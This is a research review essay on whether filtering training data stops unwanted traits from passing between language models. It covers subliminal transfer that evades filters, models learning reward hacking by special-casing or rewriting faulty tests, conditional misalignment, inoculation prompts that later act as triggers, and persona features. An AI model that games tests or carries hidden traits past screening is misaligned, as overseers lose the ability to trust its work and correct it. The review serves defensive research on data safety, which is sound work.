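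Tang and colleagues found a small effect between Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture. In 14% of runs, the student had a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain in those runs was 2.5 points. The strongest results in Pythia came after training long enough to damage the model's general command of language.

Their results were different when the students wrote the text themselves and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. A preference for bears then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. When the researchers removed animal names from the loss, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Most of the signal in that pair was therefore in the probabilities of words that did not appear in the text, where no text filter could have caught it.

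*Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports much stronger transfer between model families, using ordinary prose as the data. The teacher, Google's Gemma 3 12B, answered everyday questions while prompted to favour Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. Keyword patterns removed direct and indirect references to the subject. A judge model, given the subject and examples of how the teacher tended to hint at it, then removed anything that might be praise. Students from the Qwen and OLMo families trained on the filtered text still came to favour the teacher's subject.

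But the filtered answers still had some meaning connected to the subject. The New York dataset kept recommending public transport as a remedy for climate change, and the Stalin dataset was full of "forging ahead". The students' mistakes are further evidence of this connection. After the judge's filtering, students of the Catholic teacher often preferred Eastern Orthodoxy, and students of the Stalin teacher often chose Lenin. The filter had removed the clues that identify the exact subject but left others that fit similar subjects equally well.

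Commenters on the post objected to calling this subliminal learning, since a reader can in principle find the clues. One commenter explained the experiment to Claude Opus 4.5, gave it 1,000 examples from each of the five datasets, and asked which subject each one promoted. Claude identified three correctly. When the researchers had asked Claude a similar question without explaining subliminal learning, it got only one of those three right. It misidentified the New York data as meant to encourage hallucinations.

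*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) later found transfer between more model families. None of the filters it tested reliably prevented this, and neither did rewriting by another model. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up studies attribute the transfer to faint traces of meaning, which judge models and people can often identify by reading the data.

### When to change the filter and when to change the model

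If a trait leaves traces in the meaning of the text, a better content filter can help. The judge model in *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reduced the students' preference for the exact subject, and a stronger judge would probably have caught more. Changing the base model does little against such traces, because if one language model can pick them up, others usually can too.

Traces without meaning call for changing the student model instead of the filter. No reader could find a love of owls in a list of numbers, and a filter that keeps only digits has nothing left to remove. Training a student from a different model family usually removes the effect, but this is inconvenient for a developer that trains its new models on text from its old ones, particularly if both start from the same base model.

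A developer often can't tell in advance which kind of trace a dataset contains, and ordinary prose can contain both. Using an unrelated base model together with a strict judge would cover more cases than either alone, although *Phantom Transfer* shows that even this combination can fail.

Switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning offers much less protection. It prevented transfer in experiments with tens of thousands of examples, but not with 500,000. Dubiński and colleagues expect commercial datasets of model-written text to be considerably larger than theirs. Specially designed training methods can reduce transfer further, but they change how the student learns and leave the text unchanged.

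## Training on good answers produced for bad reasons

In ordinary training data, the author's purpose is usually relevant to the task, whereas a love of owls is irrelevant to a list of numbers. Developers mostly judge ordinary data by the answers it contains. Several experiments vary the purpose behind a set of answers while keeping the answers acceptable or even identical.

### Learning to cheat from honest code

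The most direct of these is the experiment that produced the `min_of_three` answer. In 2025, Azarbal and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to cheat on tests, which researchers call reward hacking, from data that contained no cheating.

1. They took coding problems that came with tests, one of which was wrong. Only code written to fit the faulty test could pass them all.
2. They gave the problems to GPT-4o-mini with a system prompt that told it to pass the tests, by special-casing if necessary, or go unrewarded. It cheated in 28% of its answers.
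3. They sampled ten answers per problem, used a judge model to select ones that didn't cheat, and checked the selection by hand. The resulting dataset had 146 answers, each with the reasoning that led to it.
4. They removed the system prompt, so that each answer appeared to be a response to the bare problem, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the result.
5. They tested the student on new problems of the same kind.

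The student cheated significantly more often than GPT-4o-mini had before training. Another student, trained on the same honest answers but with the system prompt that had produced them left in, cheated less often than the original model.

Azarbal and colleagues also tried training only on cheating answers. With the system prompt left in, this produced only slightly more cheating than training on honest answers with the prompt removed. A commenter on their post called that comparison misleading, because a model trained with an instruction to cheat next to every cheating answer may just learn to follow instructions. The objection seems right to me. Training on cheating answers with the prompt removed produced the most cheating of all, so filtering out those answers did reduce cheating.

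### The reasoning that passed the filter

The obvious explanation is the reasoning. According to a judge model, 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. But when the researchers read a random sample of ten traces, seven looked innocent, one was borderline, and two were very suspicious.

In one of the suspicious traces, the task was to write `max_of_three`, and a test expected 10 although the largest number was 30. GPT-4o-mini called the built-in `max` function the naive approach, guessed that the tests might expect the first number, and decided to return that number in certain cases to comply. But the code it then wrote returns the largest number.

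Such traces could raise the rate of cheating even though every one of them ends honestly. In a hypothetical example, a model considers a workaround in 10% of its answers and cheats in half of those, so it cheats 5% of the time. In the training data, 60% of the answers include reasoning about a workaround, but none involve cheating. Training on this data teaches the model both to consider workarounds more often and to reject them every time. If training moves both rates halfway towards those in the data, the model will consider a workaround in 35% of answers and cheat in 25% of those, which is nearly 9% overall.

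The same data would help a model that already cheats a lot. If it considered workarounds in 90% of answers and cheated in 70% of those, moving halfway would cut its cheating from 63% to about 26%. Azarbal and colleagues found this pattern when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates. For every model, though, the student trained without the system prompt cheated more than the one trained with it.

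The invented figures also suggest that the rise depends on incomplete learning, since a student that fitted the data perfectly would never cheat on problems like these. One commenter predicted that much longer training would lower the rate, perhaps to near zero, but the post reports no test of this.

The results on other models are also the main evidence that the effect isn't purely subliminal learning, which is usually weak or absent between different base models. Half of these traces discuss the tests openly, so a different model can pick up the connection from their meaning. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, where the researchers think some subliminal transfer may have added to it. But all the students were OpenAI models, and outsiders can't check how closely they are related.

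### Objections and the missing experiment

A dataset of 146 examples from one coding task is weak evidence for a general claim. Readers also wondered whether the judge had missed some cheats. It had missed two or three, which the researchers found by searching for words such as "incorrect" and "test" and then removed. They had first observed the effect in a multiple-choice version, which answers this worry better because the model reasoned and then picked either an honest or a special-cased solution, so no judge was needed to tell which it had picked.

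Another commenter questioned which problems the filter kept. If they were mostly ones where cheating is awkward, merely talking about cheating on them might be a sign of an unusually strong inclination to cheat. Sampling ten answers per problem weakens this objection, because a problem on which GPT-4o-mini usually cheated could still contribute an honest answer.

A more serious gap is that the researchers never trained a student on the code without the reasoning. Several commenters asked for this test and mostly expected the effect to vanish. The researchers agreed it would be valuable. They predicted that a milder change, halving the share of traces that mention tests, would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. No published study appears to have run either experiment.

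The closest later evidence is the chess experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, in which a tendency to cheat passed from teacher to student through number sequences that contained no reasoning. Each cheating rate comes from only 64 games, but three training runs gave similar results. A tendency can therefore transfer without reasoning in the training data. However, those students learned from the teacher's token probabilities, and the researchers had optimised the teacher for cheating, so the result is weak evidence about whether 146 short functions could also transfer a tendency.

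### The same insecure code for a different purpose

Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, varied the purpose differently. They fine-tuned models on code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. A second dataset contained the same code, but the user asked for it to be insecure for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on that dataset showed no broad misalignment.

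Betley and colleagues suggested that a request for teaching material gives the assistant a harmless reason to write flawed code. If so, what the student learns depends on what the code implies about its author. The two datasets contain identical responses, so a filter that inspects only the responses could not tell the datasets apart.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Conditional misalignment*, a separate study with the same lead author as the chess experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset and asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. The model gave almost no misaligned answers, which agrees with the original finding. When they wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing materials for a class, an average of 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For example, when asked what it really thought about gender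 roles, one model gave a thoughtful reply to the plain question but said that women belong in the kitchen when the question came with the note.

They call this conditional misalignment, emergent misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note, so the note alone doesn't explain the misalignment. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, then, the stated purpose confined the misalignment to conversations with reminders of that purpose, rather than preventing it.

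### Inoculation prompts

The teaching request resembles inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to the training data that asked for the unwanted behaviour, then removed it for testing. In their simplest example, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to each example, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when tested.

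For insecure code, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated misaligned answers on the standard questions. A more specific instruction, which said that the model's code often contains a subtle error, was also effective, but a similarly worded control prompt that didn't mention errors was not, which shows that the instruction's meaning mattered.

Tan and colleagues attribute this to how surprising the answer is. If the prompt already leads the model to expect a bad answer, training on one creates less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. The result of Azarbal and colleagues fits this explanation too. They removed the instruction that made talk of workarounds unsurprising, which would increase the pressure to change the student's general behaviour.

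Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation often leaves conditional misalignment behind. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same "malicious, evil" instruction and tested it under several system prompts. Misaligned answers returned under harmless prompts, such as one describing the model as "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The rate of misaligned answers reached 31% across all the prompts, including the inoculation prompt. The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

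The pattern was more extreme with a dataset of 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Most of the 90 answers, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, would look harmless to a filter. When a test question used the formatting of those 90 examples, GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. After training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did so without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time when tested with that same prompt. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back at a substantial rate. Results varied a lot between training runs, and far fewer prompts triggered the persona after training with a differently worded inoculation prompt.

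An opposite instruction may work as a trigger because the model represents it similarly to the inoculation prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that most strongly revive the suppressed behaviour have internal representations closest to the inoculation prompt's. Measures based on the text alone predicted the triggers less well. Li and colleagues report a similar result for emergent misalignment without inoculation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the distance between a test prompt and the training data, measured before any fine-tuning, correlated on average at −0.73 with how malicious the fine-tuned model's answer was.

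Other versions of inoculation have the same weakness to differing degrees. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented "quarantine" token instead of an ordinary instruction, and every related cue it tested raised misalignment. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) had more success with a stratified version of the method, which leaked less of the unwanted trait than the plain version under prompts that didn't ask for it. This held in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33 of them.

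### Whether the author's reasoning helps or harms

Inoculation can work better when a model trains on its own answers, though the improvement didn't appear in every model. Dubiński and colleagues showed this with confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, written under a prompt that asks for wrong answers. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers, 11.6% of its replies to the standard questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% after it trained on answers by Qwen3-32B.

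They also ran a comparison close to the one missing from Azarbal and colleagues' work. Qwen3-32B reasoned before giving each wrong answer, and they trained DeepSeek-V3.1 either on the reasoning and the answers or on the answers alone. Under the inoculation prompt, 3.1% of replies were misaligned after training with the reasoning and 6.3% after training without it. When Qwen had written its answers without reasoning, the figure was 18.4%.

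Here the reasoning seems to have helped, probably because it includes an innocent explanation for the wrong answer, which is that the user wants one. In the coding experiment, the reasoning seems to have done harm because so much of it was about passing faulty tests. Stripping out all reasoning could therefore remove a bad motive from one dataset but an innocent explanation from another. However, the difference between 3.1% and 6.3% is small and comes from three training runs for each dataset.

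Developers most need inoculation to work in reinforcement learning. Anthropic has reported that it cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in the company's own reinforcement learning, and the company has begun using it to train Claude. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) confirmed the benefit in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, which they trained on coding problems with faulty tests. Without a special prompt, the model learned to cheat and became broadly misaligned. When they told it in the prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still learned to cheat but was hardly more misaligned than models that had never cheated. They note that another group's earlier replication found no measurable benefit.

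Jose and Stastny then tried to supply the excuse before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 documents that present cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to endorse this view, even in debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never read the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across separate runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A general belief that such behaviour is innocent did not protect the model as an innocent purpose attached to the examples themselves had.

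### Diluting bad data

Good examples might outweigh the bad ones that a developer's filter misses. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. They asked the eight questions both on their own and with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a code template.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned, plain prompt | Misaligned, code-like prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
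| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 chat examples | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |

Mixing in just 10% chat data hid nearly all of the misalignment on plain prompts. On code-like prompts, cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data made little difference to GPT-4o. Models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code still showed some misalignment. Adding the chat data afterwards instead of mixing it in worked much better, but some misalignment remained (last row).

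The cue can also be a topic instead of a format. In another test, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this mix gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Someone who knew about the poisonous recipes would think of testing this, but a developer whose filter had missed them wouldn't know they were there.

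### How few missed cheats are enough

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured what an ordinary outcome filter misses. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the numbers or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers can check the arithmetic separately, so they know exactly which answers are cheats.

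They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. About 1.2% of the filtered data, fewer than 200 examples, were cheats. The filter could not catch them because it relied on the same test that the cheats had altered.

Without fine-tuning on the filtered data, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not cheated, fine-tuned them on that data, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Right after fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, so a check at that point would have found little. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to cheat on 96.3% of the puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

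The proportion of cheats in the training data seems to matter more than the number. Llama 3.2 3B was one of the models that cheated less than 20% of the time after training on the full dataset. When the researchers trained it on 2,000 examples, of which 100 (5%) were cheats, it cheated about 80% of the time. Two other small models levelled off at about 19% and 40% with the same proportion, and at higher rates when the proportion was larger.

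The tendency to cheat also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that a judge model classed as cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The model copied expected values from the visible tests into its code, whereas it had rewritten the test on the puzzles. That looks more like a disposition to cheat than a memorised trick, although the judge's agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial.

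### What an outcome filter leaves behind

Khalifa and colleagues also removed every cheating example before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried. This seems to contradict Azarbal and colleagues, who removed every cheating example and saw cheating rise.

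The most likely explanation is how the data was produced. In the puzzle experiment, o4-mini cheated only when it got stuck, so removing the cheats removed most of the bad motive. In the coding experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer under an instruction to pass the tests at any cost, and that instruction shaped the honest answers too. This explanation is an inference, because the two studies also differ in model, task and kind of training, and neither changed only the author's instructions.

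If it is right, a perfect outcome filter is enough when bad intent shows only in the answers the filter removes, but not when the same intent also produced the answers it keeps. A developer may not be able to tell which case applies from the filtered answers alone, so it would help to record the prompt under which a model wrote each one. One commenter on the coding experiment proposed treating all answers written under a prompt that encourages bad behaviour as contaminated, whatever they look like. Developers can easily apply that rule to their own synthetic data, but they usually don't know the prompt behind data from elsewhere, and a human author's motives are even harder to recover.

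A developer could also filter out any reasoning trace that mentions beating the tests. In the coding experiment, this would have removed between a third and a half of an already small dataset, depending on how strict the filter was. Penalising such reasoning during reinforcement learning would be riskier, because the model might learn to cheat without stating its intentions.

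## Training on human writing and on style alone

Language models wrote the training data in nearly all the fine-tuning experiments so far, but much of the text that developers sanitize comes from people. It isn't clear whether a person's dispositions pass to a student model in the same way, or whether style alone can carry a disposition. The question about style matters because most filters leave style unchanged. Research on both questions draws on an account of what changes inside a model when it becomes broadly misaligned.

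### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. These activations are long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. The researchers therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list by combining a few directions, called features, from a large fixed set. Theirs had 2.1 million features and used 64 for each token. Because so few are used at once, many of them respond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm.

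To find the features behind emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each feature responded to 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose responses had grown most. They then tested whether these features cause misaligned answers by steering models with them. Adding a relevant feature should make the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it should make the fine-tuned models behave. The researchers limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

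Wang and colleagues ended up with ten features. The strongest responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in web text, and to chat prompts that try to get round a model's rules by giving it a persona. They call it the "toxic persona" feature, and when they turned it up, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the advice and code datasets they compared.

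Wang and colleagues suggest that strengthening a bad character's features lowers the training loss by making bad advice more probable, and that the model picks up the character's other habits as a result. This is a possible mechanism for the persona account of Marks and colleagues.

The persona can also appear when a model isn't trained on another author's text. GPT-4o had been instructed to write the wrong answers in the bad-advice datasets, so models trained on them could have picked up that intent from the wording. Wang and colleagues ruled this out by using reinforcement learning. The reasoning model o3-mini wrote its own answers, and a grader rewarded inaccurate ones with a single number, which carries far less information than a text. The models still became broadly misaligned, and they sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning. Removing every trace of an author from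 a harmful answer therefore probably wouldn't make it safe to train on.

### Mistakes made by people

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed data from people. They used 6,000 vulnerable functions from public code, 5,039 poor answers to maths questions, and 1,876 general questions and answers that lacked necessary context or broke OpenAI's content policy. For comparison, they used better examples of each kind and several ordinary collections of code and maths.

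Misaligned answers appeared within five to ten training steps, but so did incoherent ones. Once the researchers excluded models that were incoherent more than 5% of the time, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. Training on flawed data was only slightly worse than training on good data, and not consistently so. The toxic persona feature stayed mostly inactive. Many of the "misaligned" answers were more silly than malicious. After training on harmless Python functions, one model suggested that a user keep a neighbour off the lawn by urinating on it every morning "to assert dominance".

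Human data did cause coherent misbehaviour in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. Before fine-tuning, this model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and about half of those recommended suicide to users with ordinary problems. Fine-tuning on harmless human data raised the rate to as much as three times that level, but mostly in the few areas where the model already misbehaved.

These results don't establish that human writing is safer to train on than model writing. Most of the people who wrote the vulnerable functions and the wrong maths had presumably just made mistakes, so there was little bad intent to pass on, and the persona account would also predict a weak effect. A fair test would need something like code in which people had deliberately hidden vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues don't rule out that clearly malicious human data would cause the real effect.

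They also had GPT-4o minimally rewrite four of the datasets. Many of the changes were hard to notice, yet models trained on the rewritten versions were less incoherent and less misaligned. The researchers suspect that training a model on text unlike its own causes these problems. If so, paraphrasing can improve the trained model without removing any bad motive, and a developer might mistake the improvement for proof that the motive was gone.

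### Tracing the features to web pages

If persona features exist before fine-tuning, the model must have learned them from pre-training text, most of which people wrote. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for that text. They first repeated the search for features in four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using bad medical, legal and security advice written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fine-tuning on this advice made 17–35% of answers misaligned. In Gemma 3 27B, steering a single feature that responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant made 62% of answers misaligned. Steering features picked at random from those that had changed most in each model almost never had such an effect.

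Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the features that cause misalignment. The models' own pre-training data isn't public, so the documents came from a similar open collection. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and abuse, and blog posts on political or moral subjects. For features related to sarcasm, the top documents shared a mocking tone but no common topic, so a content filter would have trouble catching them.

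Vetter and colleagues then tested whether such documents cause misalignment themselves. They selected 1,000 documents that scored high on a feature and had a model write a question that each one could answer. In one version, GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the human text but kept its content and tone. In another, it used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after training at the same learning rate, with the share of incoherent answers in brackets where the comparison needs it.

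| Training text | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaned-up human documents | 2.3% (73%) | 4.6% (32%) |
| New answers inspired by the same documents | 6.3% (16%) | 10.4% (10%) |
| New answers inspired by random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that training on the human documents is not enough to cause emergent misalignment, but training on model-written answers about the same material is. The choice of document also matters, as the last row shows. Answers inspired by the selected documents also caused misalignment across models. Gemma 2 reached 10.8% after training on answers derived from Gemma 3's documents.

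The contrast between human and model text is less clear than the percentages suggest, because they count incoherent answers in the total. Among coherent answers, roughly 9% of Gemma 2's and 7% of Gemma 3's were misaligned after training on the human documents, compared with 7% and 12% after training on the new answers. A model that gives mostly incoherent answers is a poor test however the percentage is calculated. With half as many human documents and a lower learning rate, both Gemma models stayed mostly coherent and under 1% of their answers were misaligned, but they had also learned less.

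The experiment also changed two things at once. The new answers were in a model's words and read like an assistant's replies, and Vetter and colleagues say they can't tell which change matters. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona the model already has to its role as an assistant, which a web page about a villain does poorly. Training on human-written replies to users would separate the two explanations.

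They also propose choosing pre-training data more carefully, so that harmful personas are weaker from the start. The evidence so far is discouraging. *Alignment Pretraining* fine-tuned four models on three harmful datasets, and all four became broadly misaligned, whether or not the researchers had filtered their pre-training data. But that filter targeted writing about AI, so it would have left most fictional villains in place.

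### Unpopular tastes

Some researchers have trained models on data that is odd in taste or manner but contains nothing harmful. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, first asked misaligned models about art and music and found that they tended to like things most people dislike. He took some of these preferences and asked Claude Sonnet 4 for similar ones. He then built a dataset in which a user asks an open question about taste and the assistant gives an unpopular answer. In one example, the assistant admits to "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos".

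After training on this data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the standard test questions. Popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, caused much less misalignment. Unpopular preferences still had an effect even when the assistant stated them mildly and explained them at length. Woodruff found similar results in Qwen2.5-32B.

This changes the content rather than the style, but no reasonable filter would remove that content. The misaligned models contributed only a selection of tastes, and nobody told Claude to write as a bad character. A commenter asked whether the trained model was evil or had merely learned to say unpopular things. Another replied that the standard tests include requests for advice, where some answers are objectively dangerous. That answers part of the objection, but a model asked what it would do as ruler of the world could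 still score badly just for being contrary.

### Toilet humour, swearing and warmth

In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 200 answers that were correct but always about excrement. For example, when asked how a farmer might improve crops, the assistant in the training data recommends manure. The trained model occasionally gave harmful answers, such as encouraging a user to mix household cleaning products, and did so more often than a control model trained on normal answers to the same questions. One of the discoverers of emergent misalignment commented that even harmless fine-tuning can produce 1–2% misaligned answers on these tests, so small effects need careful controls.

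Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on Llama 3.1 8B in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. They found that 5.88% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on unpopular tastes and 4.52% after training on the toilet humour. They treat these figures as a baseline for what unusual but harmless data does to a model's safety training. When they rescored the same answers with different judge models and scoring rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, so differences of a few points between studies mean little.

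The closest test of style with content held fixed is *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*. Its author had a model answer questions about topics from Wikipedia, then had another model add swearing without changing the facts. The rewriting model and a third one then checked that each rewrite added nothing else, such as hostility towards the reader. The author fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the examples that passed, about 2,000 in all.

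The automatic judge rated many of the resulting answers as badly misaligned, partly because it penalized swearing. Telling it to ignore the swearing reduced this bias but didn't remove it. The author read the 75 worst-rated answers and found ten that were clearly malicious and two that were merely selfish. A model trained on the polite originals gave no malicious answers. Most of the apparent misalignment was therefore tone, but a little of it seems real. The author thought all the answers fitted the kind of person who swears a lot, as the persona account would predict. These judgments rest on one person's reading of 75 answers, which is weak evidence.

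Friendly styles can change a model's dispositions too. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used rewrites that had to sound warmer while preserving the core content and every factual detail. The trained models became less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning quicker to tell users what they want to hear. But the rewrites weren't purely stylistic, because the instructions also asked for reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, which is already close to agreeing with the user.

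Style can also act as a trigger, even if the training data's author had no bad intentions. For *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples in a given style, such as answers written as lists or poems. The model became more likely to comply with harmful requests, especially when those requests asked for the same style.

### The sceptical account

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* makes the fullest case against explaining all these results by personas. Li and colleagues show that misalignment fades with distance from the training data. They also tested the effect of changing only the format and keeping the content the same. They turned bad medical advice into code that returns the same advice, and unpopular tastes into functions with names like `preferred_music_style()`. Across the models and datasets they tested, changing the format reduced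 misalignment by 52.5% on average. If the model were simply inferring a bad author, the same bad advice should have had a similar effect in either format.

They also tested whether misalignment from different datasets shares a common direction. After training on bad medical advice, Olmo 3.1 32B gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the direction associated with that misalignment lowered the rate to 1.30%, but when they instead removed the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.28%. This is strong evidence against a single evil persona but weaker evidence against personas in general, because Wang and colleagues had already found that different datasets activate different mixtures of features and lead to different kinds of misbehaviour.

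Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. The fine-tuned models' answers became less evil with distance from the training data (average correlation −0.745). The prompted models showed almost no such pattern on average (−0.082), but their four results varied widely. The correlation was −0.663 for prompted Olmo, about the same as for the fine-tuned version, and +0.693 for prompted Gemma. An evil prompt is also a crude substitute for a persona that fine-tuning has only partly strengthened.

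In *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that misalignment appears more readily when training and test prompts have a similar underlying structure. The effect also depends on the model. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on the same 13 datasets and scored the average increase in misbehaviour on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. The scores ran from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, though the training method may have modified too little of the Qwen model to change its behaviour much. Training on well-behaved answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the increase.

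Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation is based on a different combination of data and models, so nobody has yet properly tested them against each other. They also found that models trained on insecure code scored zero on average on the usual eight test questions, even though the training had increased discrimination. Many of the experiments on style rely on those questions and could have missed such changes.

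### Which account favours sanitizing

Sanitizing looks most promising if, as Li and colleagues argue, misalignment is harmful behaviour spreading to similar prompts. A filter that removes the harmful answers would then leave little to spread, and changing the format would limit the damage from any it misses. Their account is weakest on the data on unpopular tastes, because distance from the training data can predict where misaligned answers will appear but doesn't explain why a fondness for bad recorder music would produce them.

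If the persona account is right, a filter helps only if it changes what kind of author the text suggests. Removing harmful statements may not be enough, and a faithful paraphrase of text that expresses unpopular tastes would still express them. Adding an innocent reason for the content could work better than deleting anything, as it did at least partly for insecure code. Honest mistakes by human authors should do little harm even if they aren't filtered out.

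Gupta and colleagues suggest that unusual text weakens safety training whatever it says. If so, filtering the data by content would miss the cause, while rewriting it in the model's own style should help. GPT-4o's minimal rewrites of human data fit this well. But surprise can't be the whole explanation. In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, the training loss started at about 6 for the toilet humour, compared with 3 for the normal answers. *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, by another experimenter, rewrote the same data in the language of meditation, so that a farmer spreading manure became "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". The loss started even higher, at about 7, yet the trained model gave fewer harmful answers. Improving the style without the meditative language had not removed the harmful answers. A commenter objected that the model might just have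 learned to talk like a mystic, which is roughly what the persona account would predict.

A commenter on Woodruff's post suggested that having the assistant confess its unpopular tastes with embarrassment could help decide between the accounts. Someone who is sheepish about liking a bad band seems honest, while someone who says it with a smirk may want to provoke. If models infer the author's character, the embarrassed version should cause less misalignment. If misalignment depends instead on closeness to the training data, the embarrassment should make little difference, because the questions and format would be the same.

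## Defences that do not depend on sanitizing the text

Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Developers who can't rely on inspecting the text can instead measure how the data affects a model, change how they train the model, or control which model writes the data.

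### Scoring examples by their effect on activations

An activation-based screen estimates how far a training example would push a particular model towards a trait, rather than judging its text. Chen and colleagues proposed the best-known version, the projection score, in *Persona Vectors* (2025).

1. The model answers a set of questions under a prompt to be evil, and again under a prompt to be helpful.
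2. The developer averages the activations at one layer for each set of answers. The difference between the two averages is a direction v, the persona vector.
3. The developer runs the model on a training example with prompt x and response y, and records the activations a(x, y) at the same layer.
4. The model writes its own response y′ to the same prompt, and the developer records a(x, y′).
5. The score is v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

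Suppose a training response about a murder trial measures 5 along the evil direction, and the model's own response measures 4. The score is the difference, 1, because most of the 5 came from the subject. If the model's own response had measured 0, the score would be 5, and training on the example would probably push the model a long way in the evil direction.

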